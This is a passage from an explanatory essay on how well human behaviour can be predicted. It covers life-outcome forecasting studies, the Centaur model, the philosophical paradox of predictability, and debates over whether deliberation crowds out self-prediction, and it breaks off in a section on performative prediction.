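Nobody has come close to that over longer periods. The best test so far is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised and described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from an American study that had followed thousands of children, most from poorer families, since their birth in about 2000. Researchers had tested the children, visited their homes, and interviewed them, their parents and their teachers.

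The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams also saw six outcomes from when the child was fifteen for half the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's grades and "grit", whether the family had suffered material hardship or an eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

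The organisers scored the forecasts with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{total squared error of the forecasts}}{\text{total squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

so that perfect forecasts would get 1, and giving everyone the average would get 0. The best teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for everything else. A score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would have been for someone who guessed the same grade for every child.

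A simple model with four facts about each family did almost as well as the winners, and better than many teams. The facts were the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and how the child or family was doing on the same measure, or a similar one, when the child was nine. The 160 teams used many different methods, but their forecasts were closer to each other than to the truth. They all did well on the same families and badly on the same families.

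It would be easy to make these results sound much better. Only about 6% of the families had gone through an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Someone who predicted that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94% of the time, which is slightly better than Song's famous bound, and would have learned nothing about any of them. (The paper also warns that differences in how common the outcomes are make their $R^2$ scores hard to compare.)

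### Why the forecasts failed

To find out what the data had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted, and they divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{irreducible error} + \text{learning error}$$

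Irreducible error arises because children who look identical in the data get different grades. Learning error arises because the model's estimate of the average grade for those children differs from the true average. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so most children in the data have a set of answers that no other child shares.

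Some of the irreducible error came from events after the age of nine. A girl called Bella in the paper had a happy childhood, but her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. Charles went to school online, normally upstairs where his parents could see him, but in the term the study measured he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted that his average grade would be 3.15 out of 4, but it was 1.75.

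Other things had happened earlier, but nobody had recorded them. When Lola was small, her mother was involved in illegal activities, and an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Lola got 3.75, above the forecast of 3.04. At age nine, Hennessey told interviewers she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the worst of four possible answers, but it didn't show that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, and she got 1.25.

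Collecting more data won't necessarily solve the problem. Records of more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking more questions about each child would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because there would be more possible kinds of children to learn about. Lundberg and colleagues suspect that forecasts from surveys like this one will usually be poor.

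The kind of data matters as well as the amount. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958. It reports that a language model's forecasts of their cognitive ability and education were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, forecasts from their genes or expert assessments. A child's writing may well contain things that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. But the study covered different outcomes and a different generation from the Fragile Families forecasts, so it doesn't show that essays would have improved them.

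### What people choose in experiments

Laboratory experiments remove much of this difficulty. The experimenter decides what people know, what their options are and often what counts as success. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's choices across many such experiments with a single model. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices.

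Psychologists usually build a separate model for each type of task, such as choosing between gambles or learning which slot machine pays best. The version of Centaur published in *Nature* in 2025 outperformed these specialised models in almost every experiment when predicting the choices of people who weren't in its training data. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Its prediction error (log loss) averaged about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.81 bits for the specialised models. That is a real improvement, but Centaur still mispredicts people's choices in these experiments quite often.

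Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanism that could produce the behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* also argues that Centaur could probably learn to predict any data with regular patterns, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could score the same if we compare only their outputs.

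They are right that a good score doesn't show that Centaur thinks the way people do. This matters less to someone who only wants a forecast, at least if the situation resembles the experiments Centaur learned from. If the situation is very different, knowing people's goals may be more useful than knowing what they usually do, as it was on Yudkowsky's drive to the airport.

### Do the scores measure free will?

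Low scores don't show that people have free will, because they can have several causes. The model mispredicted Hennessey's grades because a questionnaire had no question about how bad things were at home. Adding one might have improved the forecast without changing how much free will she had. Error is irreducible only for a particular list of questions, so it doesn't show any chance or freedom in the child. Bella's forecast failed because her father died, which had nothing to do with what she wanted.

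Choices do cause some of the errors, but often the choices are made by someone other than the person being predicted. Lola's neighbour and grandparents decided to help her. When Charles's mother found out about his grades, she told him "no more downstairs", and he went back to getting As. A forecaster with a survey from when Charles was nine couldn't have known she would do this. But anyone who knew she was watching his grades and ready to act could have been fairly confident that his grades would recover.

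Groups are easier to predict than individuals, whether or not their members choose freely, for the same reason that 1,000 coin tosses are easier to predict than one. Suppose that each of 1,000 families has a 6% chance of being evicted, and that one family's eviction doesn't affect another's. Nobody can say which families will be evicted, but the total has about a 95% chance of being between 45 and 75. Being able to predict the total doesn't mean that any particular family was bound to be evicted, or that the families' decisions made no difference. The prediction can also be far off if something affects all the families at once, such as a recession or a new rent law.

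A high score doesn't show that nobody chose, either. List's friends can predict his soft drink because they know what he likes, and forecasts from phone records work for much the same reason. The office worker is at her desk at ten on Tuesday because she chose the job and still wants it. That decision made thousands of later hours easy to forecast. She can resign whenever she likes, and the forecasts will probably be poor for a few weeks afterwards. Then she will find another job, and her location will soon be predictable from her phone records again.

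## Can an agent always defeat a prediction of what it will do?

An agent can defeat a prediction of its action if it learns of the prediction in time, can do something else, and wants to prove the prediction wrong. Researchers checked the forecasts of people's locations and grades against records of what those people had already done, so the people had no chance to defeat them. But if someone told the office worker at nine on Tuesday that she would be at her desk at ten, she could go to the park instead.

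This is puzzling if determinism is true. The state of the world at nine would then fix where she is at ten, so it seems somebody with enough information could work it out and tell her. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability, and some think it reveals something about free will.

### The paradox

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, give a very clear version. A predictor has to forecast how someone will vote in a referendum. Call the vote $A$, which is either 0 or 1. At a fixed time before the vote, the predictor writes its forecast, $P$, on a slip of paper. It succeeds if

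$$P = A$$

Now suppose that the voter sees the slip, and that she always does the opposite of what anyone predicts. Then

$$A = \text{not-}P$$

so the predictor has to write down a number for which

$$P = \text{not-}P$$

and there isn't one. If it writes 0 she votes 1, and if it writes 1 she votes 0. Rummens and Cuypers let the predictor know everything about the voter and calculate as fast as it likes. This doesn't help, because more information doesn't give the equation a solution.

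The predictor may still be able to work out how she will vote. Suppose it writes 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this can work out that she will vote 1. So can the predictor, but it can't write 1 without making that prediction false.

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell gives a version with probabilities. A machine predicts what people will do with 99% accuracy, as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel who does something if the machine gives a probability below 50% that he will do it, and otherwise doesn't. Researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

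The machine can't predict Bob well, whatever probability it gives. If it gives 99%, Bob refrains, and the forecast scores 6.6 bits of surprise. Its best forecast is 50%, which scores 1 bit, the same as an even guess from someone who has never met him. But a researcher who knows Bob's rule and has read the machine's forecast can predict him with certainty.

### A two-line program can do it

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you tell the box that it will flash red, it flashes green, and vice versa. The same thing takes two lines of computer code:

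```
prediction = input("red or green? ")
print("green" if prediction == "red" else "red")
```

This program is deterministic, and it defeats every forecast you type in lower case. Hardly anyone would say it has free will, so being able to defeat predictions isn't enough for free will.

The box is also very easy to control. If you want the green light, you can tell it that it will flash red. You can get whichever light you want, so your empowerment over it is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible results. His sister can control Bob in the same way. If she wants him to stay at home, she only has to announce that there is a 90% chance he will go out.

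Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" who always does what the prediction says. If the voter were a fatalist, the predictor could write anything on the slip and be right. Whoever writes the slip controls the fatalist just as well as the rebel, who always refutes the prediction.

### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor couldn't fully predict its own future, even in a world that obeyed classical physics. One of his arguments relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that certain mathematical systems always leave some questions undecidable. Popper imagined asking a predicting machine whether it could later answer such a question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could print an error message whenever it received a mathematical question, and could easily predict this.

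From 1960 on, Donald MacKay developed a different argument about a person whose brain works like clockwork. A scientist who observes the brain without disturbing it might predict what the person will choose. But if the person believes the prediction, the belief changes the brain, and the scientist's calculation was for a brain without that belief. MacKay concluded that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it.

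Rummens and Cuypers object that this depends on the implausible idea that a prediction is true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard and believed it. Suppose I silently predict that you will trip on a step, and you do. Most of us would say my prediction was true, but on MacKay's view it wasn't, because a warning would have made you look down.

In 1965 Michael Scriven claimed to have found an "essential unpredictability" in human behaviour. In his version, nobody reveals the prediction, but a person with the same information and abilities as the predictor can work it out and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that this information couldn't imply what the person would do. Rummens and Cuypers think he confused what the information implies with what a predictor can produce. In a deterministic world, a full description of the past implies both what the predictor will write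 and what the person will do, even when the two differ.

They seem to be right about that, but Scriven's version shows that keeping a forecast secret isn't always enough. If Bob had his own copy of the prediction machine, he could run it himself and then do something other than what it predicted.

### Does it matter who calculates faster?

David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966) and the statistician I. J. Good (1971) thought the paradox had something to do with speed. Suppose the predictor is about to write 0, works out that the voter will respond by voting 1, and decides to write 1 instead. The voter works this out too and switches to 0, and so on, so whoever calculates faster should win.

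Rummens and Cuypers consider three ways this race could go. If both sides calculate at a finite speed, the result depends on the details, but we can imagine a faster voter for any given predictor. If both are infinitely fast, the answer flips between 0 and 1 forever. If only the predictor is infinitely fast, it can win, but only by making its forecast too late for the voter to react. A forecast made, say, a hundredth of a second ahead isn't very informative, because little can change in that time.

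*One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) gives an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor must forecast whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon, and record its forecast by pressing a blue or red button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button the predictor pressed and lights the other bulb. A faster predictor would also be wrong, because it would still have to press a button at 11:59, leaving the circuit a whole minute to respond.

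The agent's speed of calculation matters in Scriven's version, because the person has to finish calculating the prediction before acting, but not when the agent only has to read the forecast and has time to act on it.

### Where does Laplace's demon go wrong?

The ideal observer who knows every particle and every law is often called Laplace's demon, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined one in 1814. In a deterministic world, it should be able to predict everything. What happens when it has to tell the box which light will flash?

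Ismael compares this to the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather before the grandfather has children. Something has to stop him, so perhaps his gun jams or he slips. It would be very strange if determinism required accidents like these whenever someone switched on a box with two lights.

Rummens and Cuypers answer that determinism guarantees success only to an external predictor, one outside the universe. In their argument, the laws and the starting state of the universe fix both the written forecast $P$ and the action $A$. An external predictor has a third quantity, its own forecast $P^*$, which it can set equal to $A$. An embedded predictor, which is part of the world it predicts, has only $P$ and $A$. Since both are already fixed, nothing guarantees that they are equal, though they often are. For example, astronomers' calculations have some gravitational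 effect on Jupiter, but it is far too small to spoil a forecast of its position.

This is correct, but a predictor inside the universe can also succeed. A colleague who knows which button the superintelligence will press can write the right colour on a card and put it in a drawer. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that an embedded predictor can hold the correct answer in its memory but can't reveal it without making it false. He also suggests dropping the idea of an external predictor, because it isn't clear what powers a being outside the universe would have.

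Ismael argues that a demon inside the world could never collect the information it needs. In Newton's physics, the demon can't predict the future from a list of every particle it has found unless it also knows that nothing else exists. In Einstein's, nothing travels faster than light, so something the demon couldn't detect at 11:59 could affect the bulb at noon. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences* (2023) illustrates this with a Larry Niven story in which the centre of the galaxy has exploded. Radiation is heading for Earth, but the sky will look normal until it arrives.

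This is a good reason to deny that determinism makes an embedded demon possible, but it doesn't explain why the box defeats the demon's prediction. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor could guess correctly that its list of particles was complete. The box would still defeat its forecast. And when somebody else tells the box a colour, we can predict what it will do without knowing anything about the centre of the galaxy.

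Another part of Ismael's account deals with this much better. The prediction is one of the causes of what the box does, so the demon can't predict the light without first predicting its own prediction, and whatever prediction it settles on changes what the light will do.

Dorst wants a deeper explanation. He imagines that a researcher, Avi, guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a box with two lights and then feed the result into the box. If he calculates correctly, her guess must be wrong, however she changes it. Dorst finds this bizarre if the laws already exist when she makes her guess. He proposes that the laws are only a summary of everything that ever happens. Trey's experiment would then help to determine the laws that Avi is trying to guess. Dorst admits that this solution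 also requires the future not to exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with modern physics.

A simpler answer seems to be that Avi could be right and Trey wrong. If her guess is correct, it implies which colour Trey will feed into the box and that the box will flash the other one. Trey can't produce the correct colour, because the colour he produces is part of what he has to calculate. Dorst agrees that it is obvious why nobody can correctly guess the light if the guess goes into the box, and Trey's result goes into the box too. Dorst reports that two other philosophers, Garrett and Joaquin, think the impossibility needs no explanation. It probably doesn't need one that changes our view of the laws of nature.

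### The halting problem and free will

Askell sets out three assumptions behind Bob's case that can't all be true:

- Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process;
- Rebellion: there is a process that, whenever it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, does something else;
- Co-implementation: someone can successfully run the two processes together.

She notes that several other puzzles have the same structure. In the grandfather paradox, people usually give up Rebellion and accept that the time traveller can't kill his grandfather. In the halting problem, they give up Prediction.

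The halting problem, which comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, is whether one procedure could determine, for any computer program, whether it will ever stop. Some programs never do, such as one that tries to print the last digit of pi (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If such a procedure existed, you could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code, then ran for ever if the answer was "stops" and stopped if the answer was "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist.

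Askell finds it implausible that Bob couldn't rebel, and unsatisfactory to suppose that the machine would break down every time the researchers tried the experiment. The remaining option is to give up Prediction and accept that even complete information about an agent isn't always enough for an accurate forecast. She doubts that this should worry us much, because in these cases the forecast affects the behavior being forecast.

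Victor Gijsbers argues that the whole paradox comes from Turing's proof. According to Takács, Gijsbers thinks that even a predictor outside the universe would fail if it used a method the agent could also run. Rummens replies that nothing is undecidable in some clear examples. If the predictor writes 0 by default, anyone can work out that the rebellious voter will vote 1. Rummens seems right about the voter and the box, which only read a forecast. Gijsbers's argument fits Scriven's version better, because in that version the agent runs the predictor's method.

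*Uncomputability and free will* argues from a proof like Turing's that free will must involve something that no program can compute and that comes from outside physics. But the proof shows only that no single program can predict every agent, not that there is an agent that no program can predict. The agent that defeats the predictor in the paper's proof is itself a program, which runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of what it predicts.

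In *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, Doyle proposes that we have free will if we can do something that Laplace's demon wouldn't expect, and connects this with undecidability. But a pinball machine can be unpredictable in this way without having free will. Quanta Magazine describes one, designed by the physicist Cristopher Moore, whose bumpers can carry out any computation a computer can. The ball drops out of the bottom when the computation ends, so there is no general method for working out whether it will ever come out.

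Takács is more cautious, and accepts that the paradox does little to explain what free will is. Takács argues that free will requires actions that no predictor could calculate in advance. On this argument, the paradox removes an obstacle to free will by refuting "scientific determinism", the view that every event is calculable.

This has two problems. First, List's friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, and his choice still seems free, so it isn't clear that free will requires unpredictable actions. Second, the Consequence Argument only requires the past and the laws of nature to fix what we do, and they can do that whether or not anyone could announce it correctly. For example, the past fixes every word that the two-line program prints.

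### Which predictions are safe?

A prediction is bound to fail only if it has to reach an agent who is determined to defy it and has the time and ability to do so. Most people aren't that determined, so published predictions can still come true. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that we have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions of what we will do. If you discover that someone is using a prediction to manipulate you, you may refuse to go along with it. But if someone predicts that you will help your neighbour fix his shed tomorrow, and you see no good reason not to, you may well turn up.

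This kind of control is compatible with determinism. It is closer than Bob's rule to what people usually want from free will, because your own reasons determine whether you confirm the prediction. But it doesn't show that anyone has free will, since a slightly longer program could also confirm some predictions and defeat others.

The paradox also does not affect a forecast that the agent neither sees nor works out. In an example from Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, Pippa is considering a job in Hong Kong, and her friend Janet is sure that she will stay in Michigan. As long as Janet keeps this prediction to herself, it does not influence Pippa's decision, and Janet turns out to be right.

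Some forecasts are safe even if the agent knows about them and hates them. The man falling off the pier will get wet even if you tell him he will. Others are fairly safe because the agent would have to give up too much to defeat them. If you tell the friend who is driving you to the airport that he will turn left at the next junction, he can turn right to annoy you and still get you there. To defeat a forecast that you will catch your flight, he would have to make you miss it. Kasparov could easily defeat a forecast that he will win his next game of chess, but he would have to lose.

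## Can an agent predict its own decisions?

People often predict their own decisions, and most do it well enough to make plans such as booking a holiday. Philosophers disagree about whether you can also predict a decision while you are still making it. An outside forecaster has to rely on evidence about you, while you have the same evidence and can also find out what you will do by deciding.

### Losing a match and throwing it

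In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper from April, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the question of whether you will lose a match from the question of whether to lose it. She uses the example of two players who both expect to lose their matches tomorrow. One has studied her opponent's results and thinks he is better than she is. She used evidence to answer whether she will lose, a question anyone could ask about any player. The other player expects to lose because she has decided to throw her match. She considered reasons for losing and answered whether to lose, a question only she can settle.

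Predicting what you will do can't replace deciding what to do. Hieronymi imagines that neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But to walk intentionally, you still have to decide to, and you will do that because something about walking seems good to you.

But a prediction can be one of your reasons for a decision. You might throw the match because you expect to lose anyway and want to save your strength.

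### Knowing without looking

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, claimed that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. She compared a man who shops from a list to a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Both may have the same list. But as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, a short article on Anscombe's work, if the list and the basket don't match, the detective corrects his list and the shopper corrects his basket.

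A decision about tomorrow is like a shopper's list, because when your actions don't match it, you usually try to correct the actions rather than the decision. If you decide to get up at six but wake at eight, you would usually set a louder alarm for the next day.

Anscombe thought that someone who directs a project without seeing it can know what is happening because he gave the orders, but she found it hard to say how this is knowledge if nobody carries them out. One answer, in *How We Know What We're Doing*, is that we infer what we are doing from what we intend, which would make it knowledge from evidence, though not from observation. Hieronymi thinks instead that we are entitled to rely on our own agency until something shows that we can't. Both views seem to imply that someone who has slept through the last nine alarms shouldn't count on getting up for the next one just because he intends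 to.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman goes further and treats an intention as a kind of prediction. In Holton's summary (*Free Will XV*), Velleman holds that to intend to do something is to believe that you will do it because of that very belief.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, explains how this could work with the example of Tamsin, who can't decide whether to go to bed or stay up reading and finds the two about equally attractive. Velleman thinks that agents also want to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, which gives them some motivation to do what they expect to do. This extra motivation tips the balance, so Tamsin does whichever of the two she comes to believe she will do.

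So she could form either belief and be right. Velleman calls this "epistemic freedom", and he thinks we mistake it for an open future. An agent can have this freedom even when she has proof of what she will do. In an example Velleman adapts from Anscombe, a doctor tells a patient where the nurse is about to take him, and the nurse treats this as an instruction. Even if the doctor's evidence proves that the patient will go to the operating theatre, the doctor could have named a ward instead and his statement would have been true, because the nurse would have taken the patient there.

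Beliefs about other people's actions can be self-fulfilling too. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a mind-reader who will snap her fingers if and only if you believe that she will. The evidence seems to leave you free to believe either that she will or that she won't. If she instead snaps them exactly when you don't believe she will, neither belief will be right, and you face the same problem as someone forecasting Bob, the rebel who defies every prediction.

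Fernandes objects that Velleman justifies Tamsin's belief only after she has formed it. Once she believes that she will stay up, she has good evidence that she will, but that doesn't justify her in forming the belief when she has no such evidence, or has evidence against it. Velleman's account also seems to require that she can believe things at will, which is at least as puzzling as the freedom he wanted to explain.

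Velleman accepts another awkward result. If Tamsin is so tired that believing she would stay up wouldn't keep her up, she isn't epistemically free, so on his account she can't decide to go to bed. Most people would say that she can, and that it is an easy decision.

Fernandes prefers a simpler explanation, which is that our options seem open partly because we don't yet know which one we will choose.

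### Betting on your own order

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that deliberation "crowds out" prediction, meaning that while you are choosing between options, you shouldn't assign probabilities to which one you will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak version of this claim from a strong one. The weak version says that you must regard each option as a serious possibility, so you can't be certain which you will take. The strong version says that you can't assign any probability to taking an option, even an uncertain one such as 70%.

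Their main argument relies on measuring probabilities with bets. If you would pay up to £7 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, you presumably think the chance of rain is 70%.

Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine, and red is worth £3 more to her than white. The waiter offers her a ticket that costs £9 and pays £10 if she orders red. She can buy or decline the ticket and order either wine, so she has four options.

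| What she does | Value to her, compared with white and no ticket |
|---|---|
| Orders red with the ticket | £4 |
| Orders red without it | £3 |
| Orders white without it | £0 |
| Orders white with the ticket | −£9 |

She should buy the ticket at any price below £10 and order red, so her betting price implies that she is 100% certain to order red. If the waiter instead sells a ticket that pays £10 for ordering white, she should buy it at any price below £7 and switch to white. That price suggests a 70% chance of white, and the two chances add up to 170%. If the prize for white were £100, she should pay up to £97.

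These prices aren't probabilities. As Spohn argued in 1977, whether you accept a bet on your own act depends only on how much you would gain by it. The price of the second ticket shows what it would take to change the diner's mind.

Levi uses the first ticket to argue as follows:

1. If betting prices give probabilities, the diner must be certain that she will order red.
2. If she is certain of that, ordering white isn't a serious possibility for her, so red is her only option.
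3. The rules of rational choice then have nothing to rule out.
4. Those rules should sometimes rule something out, so she shouldn't assign probabilities to her options.

He grants that she could assign these probabilities without contradicting herself, as long as she didn't use them for betting, but he thinks they would be useless to her when deliberating.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, criticises the betting argument. If the diner has any doubt that she will order red after paying for the ticket, she may be wary of buying it. Levi replies that "buy the ticket and order red" is one of her options, so she must believe that choosing it is enough to bring it about. This assumption is reasonable for ordering wine but less so for an act she must carry out next month.

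### Does it matter if you know the odds?

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that the bets only show that betting is a bad way to measure some beliefs. He is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably still be awake at five in the morning. The bet would change the belief it was supposed to measure, but he still had that belief beforehand.

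He also denies that being certain about a choice leaves an agent with only one option. He imagines a restaurant that serves shots of petrol, where he is certain that he won't order one, although he is able to. And a diner who is certain that she will choose rationally may still need to work out which choice is rational.

Hájek argues that we seem to have probabilities for our own choices all the time. Suppose you are choosing between jobs at two universities and one raises its offer by $10,000. You are now more likely to go there, and you can know this before you decide. If you can't assign a probability to your own choice, you can't assign one to anything that depends on it either. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Levi's rule would stop him from having a view on how likely she is to worry.

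One might fear that such probabilities would lead to bad reasoning, such as "I'll probably have another drink, so I should". The philosopher James Joyce agrees that this reasoning is always fallacious, but denies that the probabilities are to blame. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* quotes his formula for the expected value of an act $A$:

$$\text{Exp}(A) = \sum_S P(S \,\|\, A)\, u(A, S)$$

For each possible state $S$ of the world, you multiply its probability if you do $A$ by the value of doing $A$ in that state, and then add up the results. Suppose that catching a flight is worth 100 to you and missing it is worth 0. The bridge gives you an 80% chance of catching it and the tunnel 90%, so the bridge is worth 80 and the tunnel 90. You may be 95% sure that you will take the bridge out of habit, but that figure doesn't appear anywhere in the calculation. Joyce says that the probabilities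 of acts "wash out". (Someone like Bob is an exception of a sort, because he enjoys defying predictions, and so a prediction changes what his options are worth to him.)

This answers the fear, but it also supports Spohn's complaint that the probabilities play no part in the decision. Hájek replies that some theories do use them. In Brian Skyrms's model, for example, you start with a probability for each option, raise it for those that look better than your current mixture of options, and repeat until one is close to 100%. In this model, deliberating consists largely of revising your predictions about what you will do.

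In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think the two sides are partly talking past each other. In one of their examples, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision and the second for a forecast. After you forecast wrongly for a week, she sarcastically asks whether you will have toast today and whether you expect to order toast today. It is hard to hear the second question as a new one. When you ask yourself what you are going to do now, you normally answer by considering what to do. The philosopher Richard Moran calls this feature "transparency".

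Liu and Price conclude that you can't predict an act from evidence about yourself while you are deliberating about it. They allow that you might remember an earlier estimate, or that a phone in your pocket might produce a new one, but they don't think either is your present view, because you are the one responsible for settling the matter. Hájek objects that this leaves gaps in which you have no view about what you will do. They reply that a detective who was 75% sure the butler did it may also have no settled view for an hour or so while thinking over new evidence.

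That seems a fair description of ordering breakfast. It may not fit decisions that take longer, where people can hear a forecast about themselves and believe it before they have made up their minds.

### Being certain before you decide

Hieronymi describes "happy cases," in which you predict that you will do what you also think you should do. For example, you might be certain that you will marry your partner, for the same reasons your best friend is certain of it. This certainty is no reason not to decide to marry them.

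Hieronymi directs these cases against an idea she traces to Kant, that we predict and decide from separate "standpoints". On this view, you have to set aside your forecasts when you decide, or at least stop treating the result as certain. She thinks this confuses being certain of an outcome with being unable to affect it. If your efforts can't affect an outcome, there is usually no point in deliberating about whether to change it, but that has nothing to do with how certain the outcome is.

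| | Depends on your decision | Impervious to your efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Marrying the partner you love | Dying some day |
| Uncertain | Which wine you will order | A genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming fatal |

It makes sense to plan around both outcomes in the right-hand column, although one is uncertain. In the marriage example, you are certain of the outcome partly because you are certain of your decision. If you concluded that you could skip the decision, the wedding would not happen.

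An opponent can reply that you are certain only because you have already decided. Going over the reasons that convince your friend convinced you too, so your certainty is practical knowledge, which comes from an intention, rather than a prediction. Hieronymi answers with a case that relies on testimony. Your best friend knows you very well and is sure that you will adopt a child. You trust her and admit that she is right. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to see them, so you confidently predict that you will adopt without having decided to. As you gradually reach the decision, you don't need to forget what she told you, and you will probably trust her even more.

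This reply is convincing. You could clear out the spare room because of her forecast, but you wouldn't count it as a reason to adopt. Being 99% sure that you will adopt is enough to contradict the strong version of Levi's thesis, even if nobody is ever completely certain in such a case. The case is also a problem for Fernandes's explanation, because the choice still seems to be yours even though you think you know how it will go.

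### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes you predict that you won't do what you think you should. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book. He has strong reasons to write the review, but he knows that he always puts things off and probably won't write it.

Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining so that the editor can ask someone else is worth 6, and accepting but never writing it is worth 0. If there is a 20% chance that the reviewer will write it after accepting, then accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he should decline. He should accept only if the chance is above 60%.

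Here self-prediction should guide the choice, and Joyce's formula allows it. Procrastinate is choosing now between accepting and declining, and the chance that he will accept still cancels out. But he has to take into account whether he will write the review next month, which is part of the state of the world. Levi and Spohn can agree, because their thesis covers only the options you are choosing between now.

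Changing the forecast would be better still. Hieronymi mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and suggests that Procrastinate could make a side bet on finishing. If a bet raised his chance of writing the review to 90% and the trouble of arranging it counted as −1, accepting would be worth 9 − 1 = 8, more than declining is worth. She still sees a defect in this, because he has to manage his future self as if it were someone else. He might instead simply resolve to do better, but that seems irresponsible when an editor is relying on him.

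Predicting your own failures can also become an excuse. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend who has come into some money and says he will gamble it away. He agrees there are better uses for it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, as anyone who knows him would. He treats his conduct as something to speculate about, even though it is up to him.

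Hieronymi discusses a subtler case from the philosopher Stephen White. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets. He expects to give away his friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, while it will make him popular. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would hurt his friend much more. Pierre makes the same prediction and betrays the same secret in both versions. According to White, the difference is that the first Pierre uses his weakness to get something a more loyal friend would have to give up, while the second limits the harm his weakness will do.

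How much you learn about your own future by making a decision depends on how often you do what you decide. Suppose you think two acts equally likely before you decide between them, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If you carry out 95% of your decisions, deciding cuts this to 0.29 bits. If you carry out only half, you still have 1 bit. Procrastinate carries out 20%, so after deciding to write the review he has 0.72 bits, and his best prediction is that he won't write it. If he always decides to write his reviews and rarely does, his editor can predict him just as well from whether he wrote the last twenty.

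## What happens when a forecast changes the behaviour it forecasts?

A forecast may come true because somebody acted on it, or turn out wrong for the same reason. If a bank predicts that a customer will probably default on a loan, it may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this example of a self-fulfilling forecast. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If an app reports that a road is quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a forecast of an epidemic leads to drastic public health measures, the epidemic may be much smaller than forecast (an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, 2020).

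The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. He thought that any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did, and so turn out wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*).

Election forecasts have the same problem. When a newspaper reports that a candidate is ahead, some voters may switch to her (a bandwagon effect) and others may switch to her opponent (an underdog effect). *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that people still dispute which effect is the norm. Either could make a forecast wrong if the forecaster ignores it.

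### Forecasting the reaction too

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, writing about prices, argued that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions. Suppose a pollster knows that

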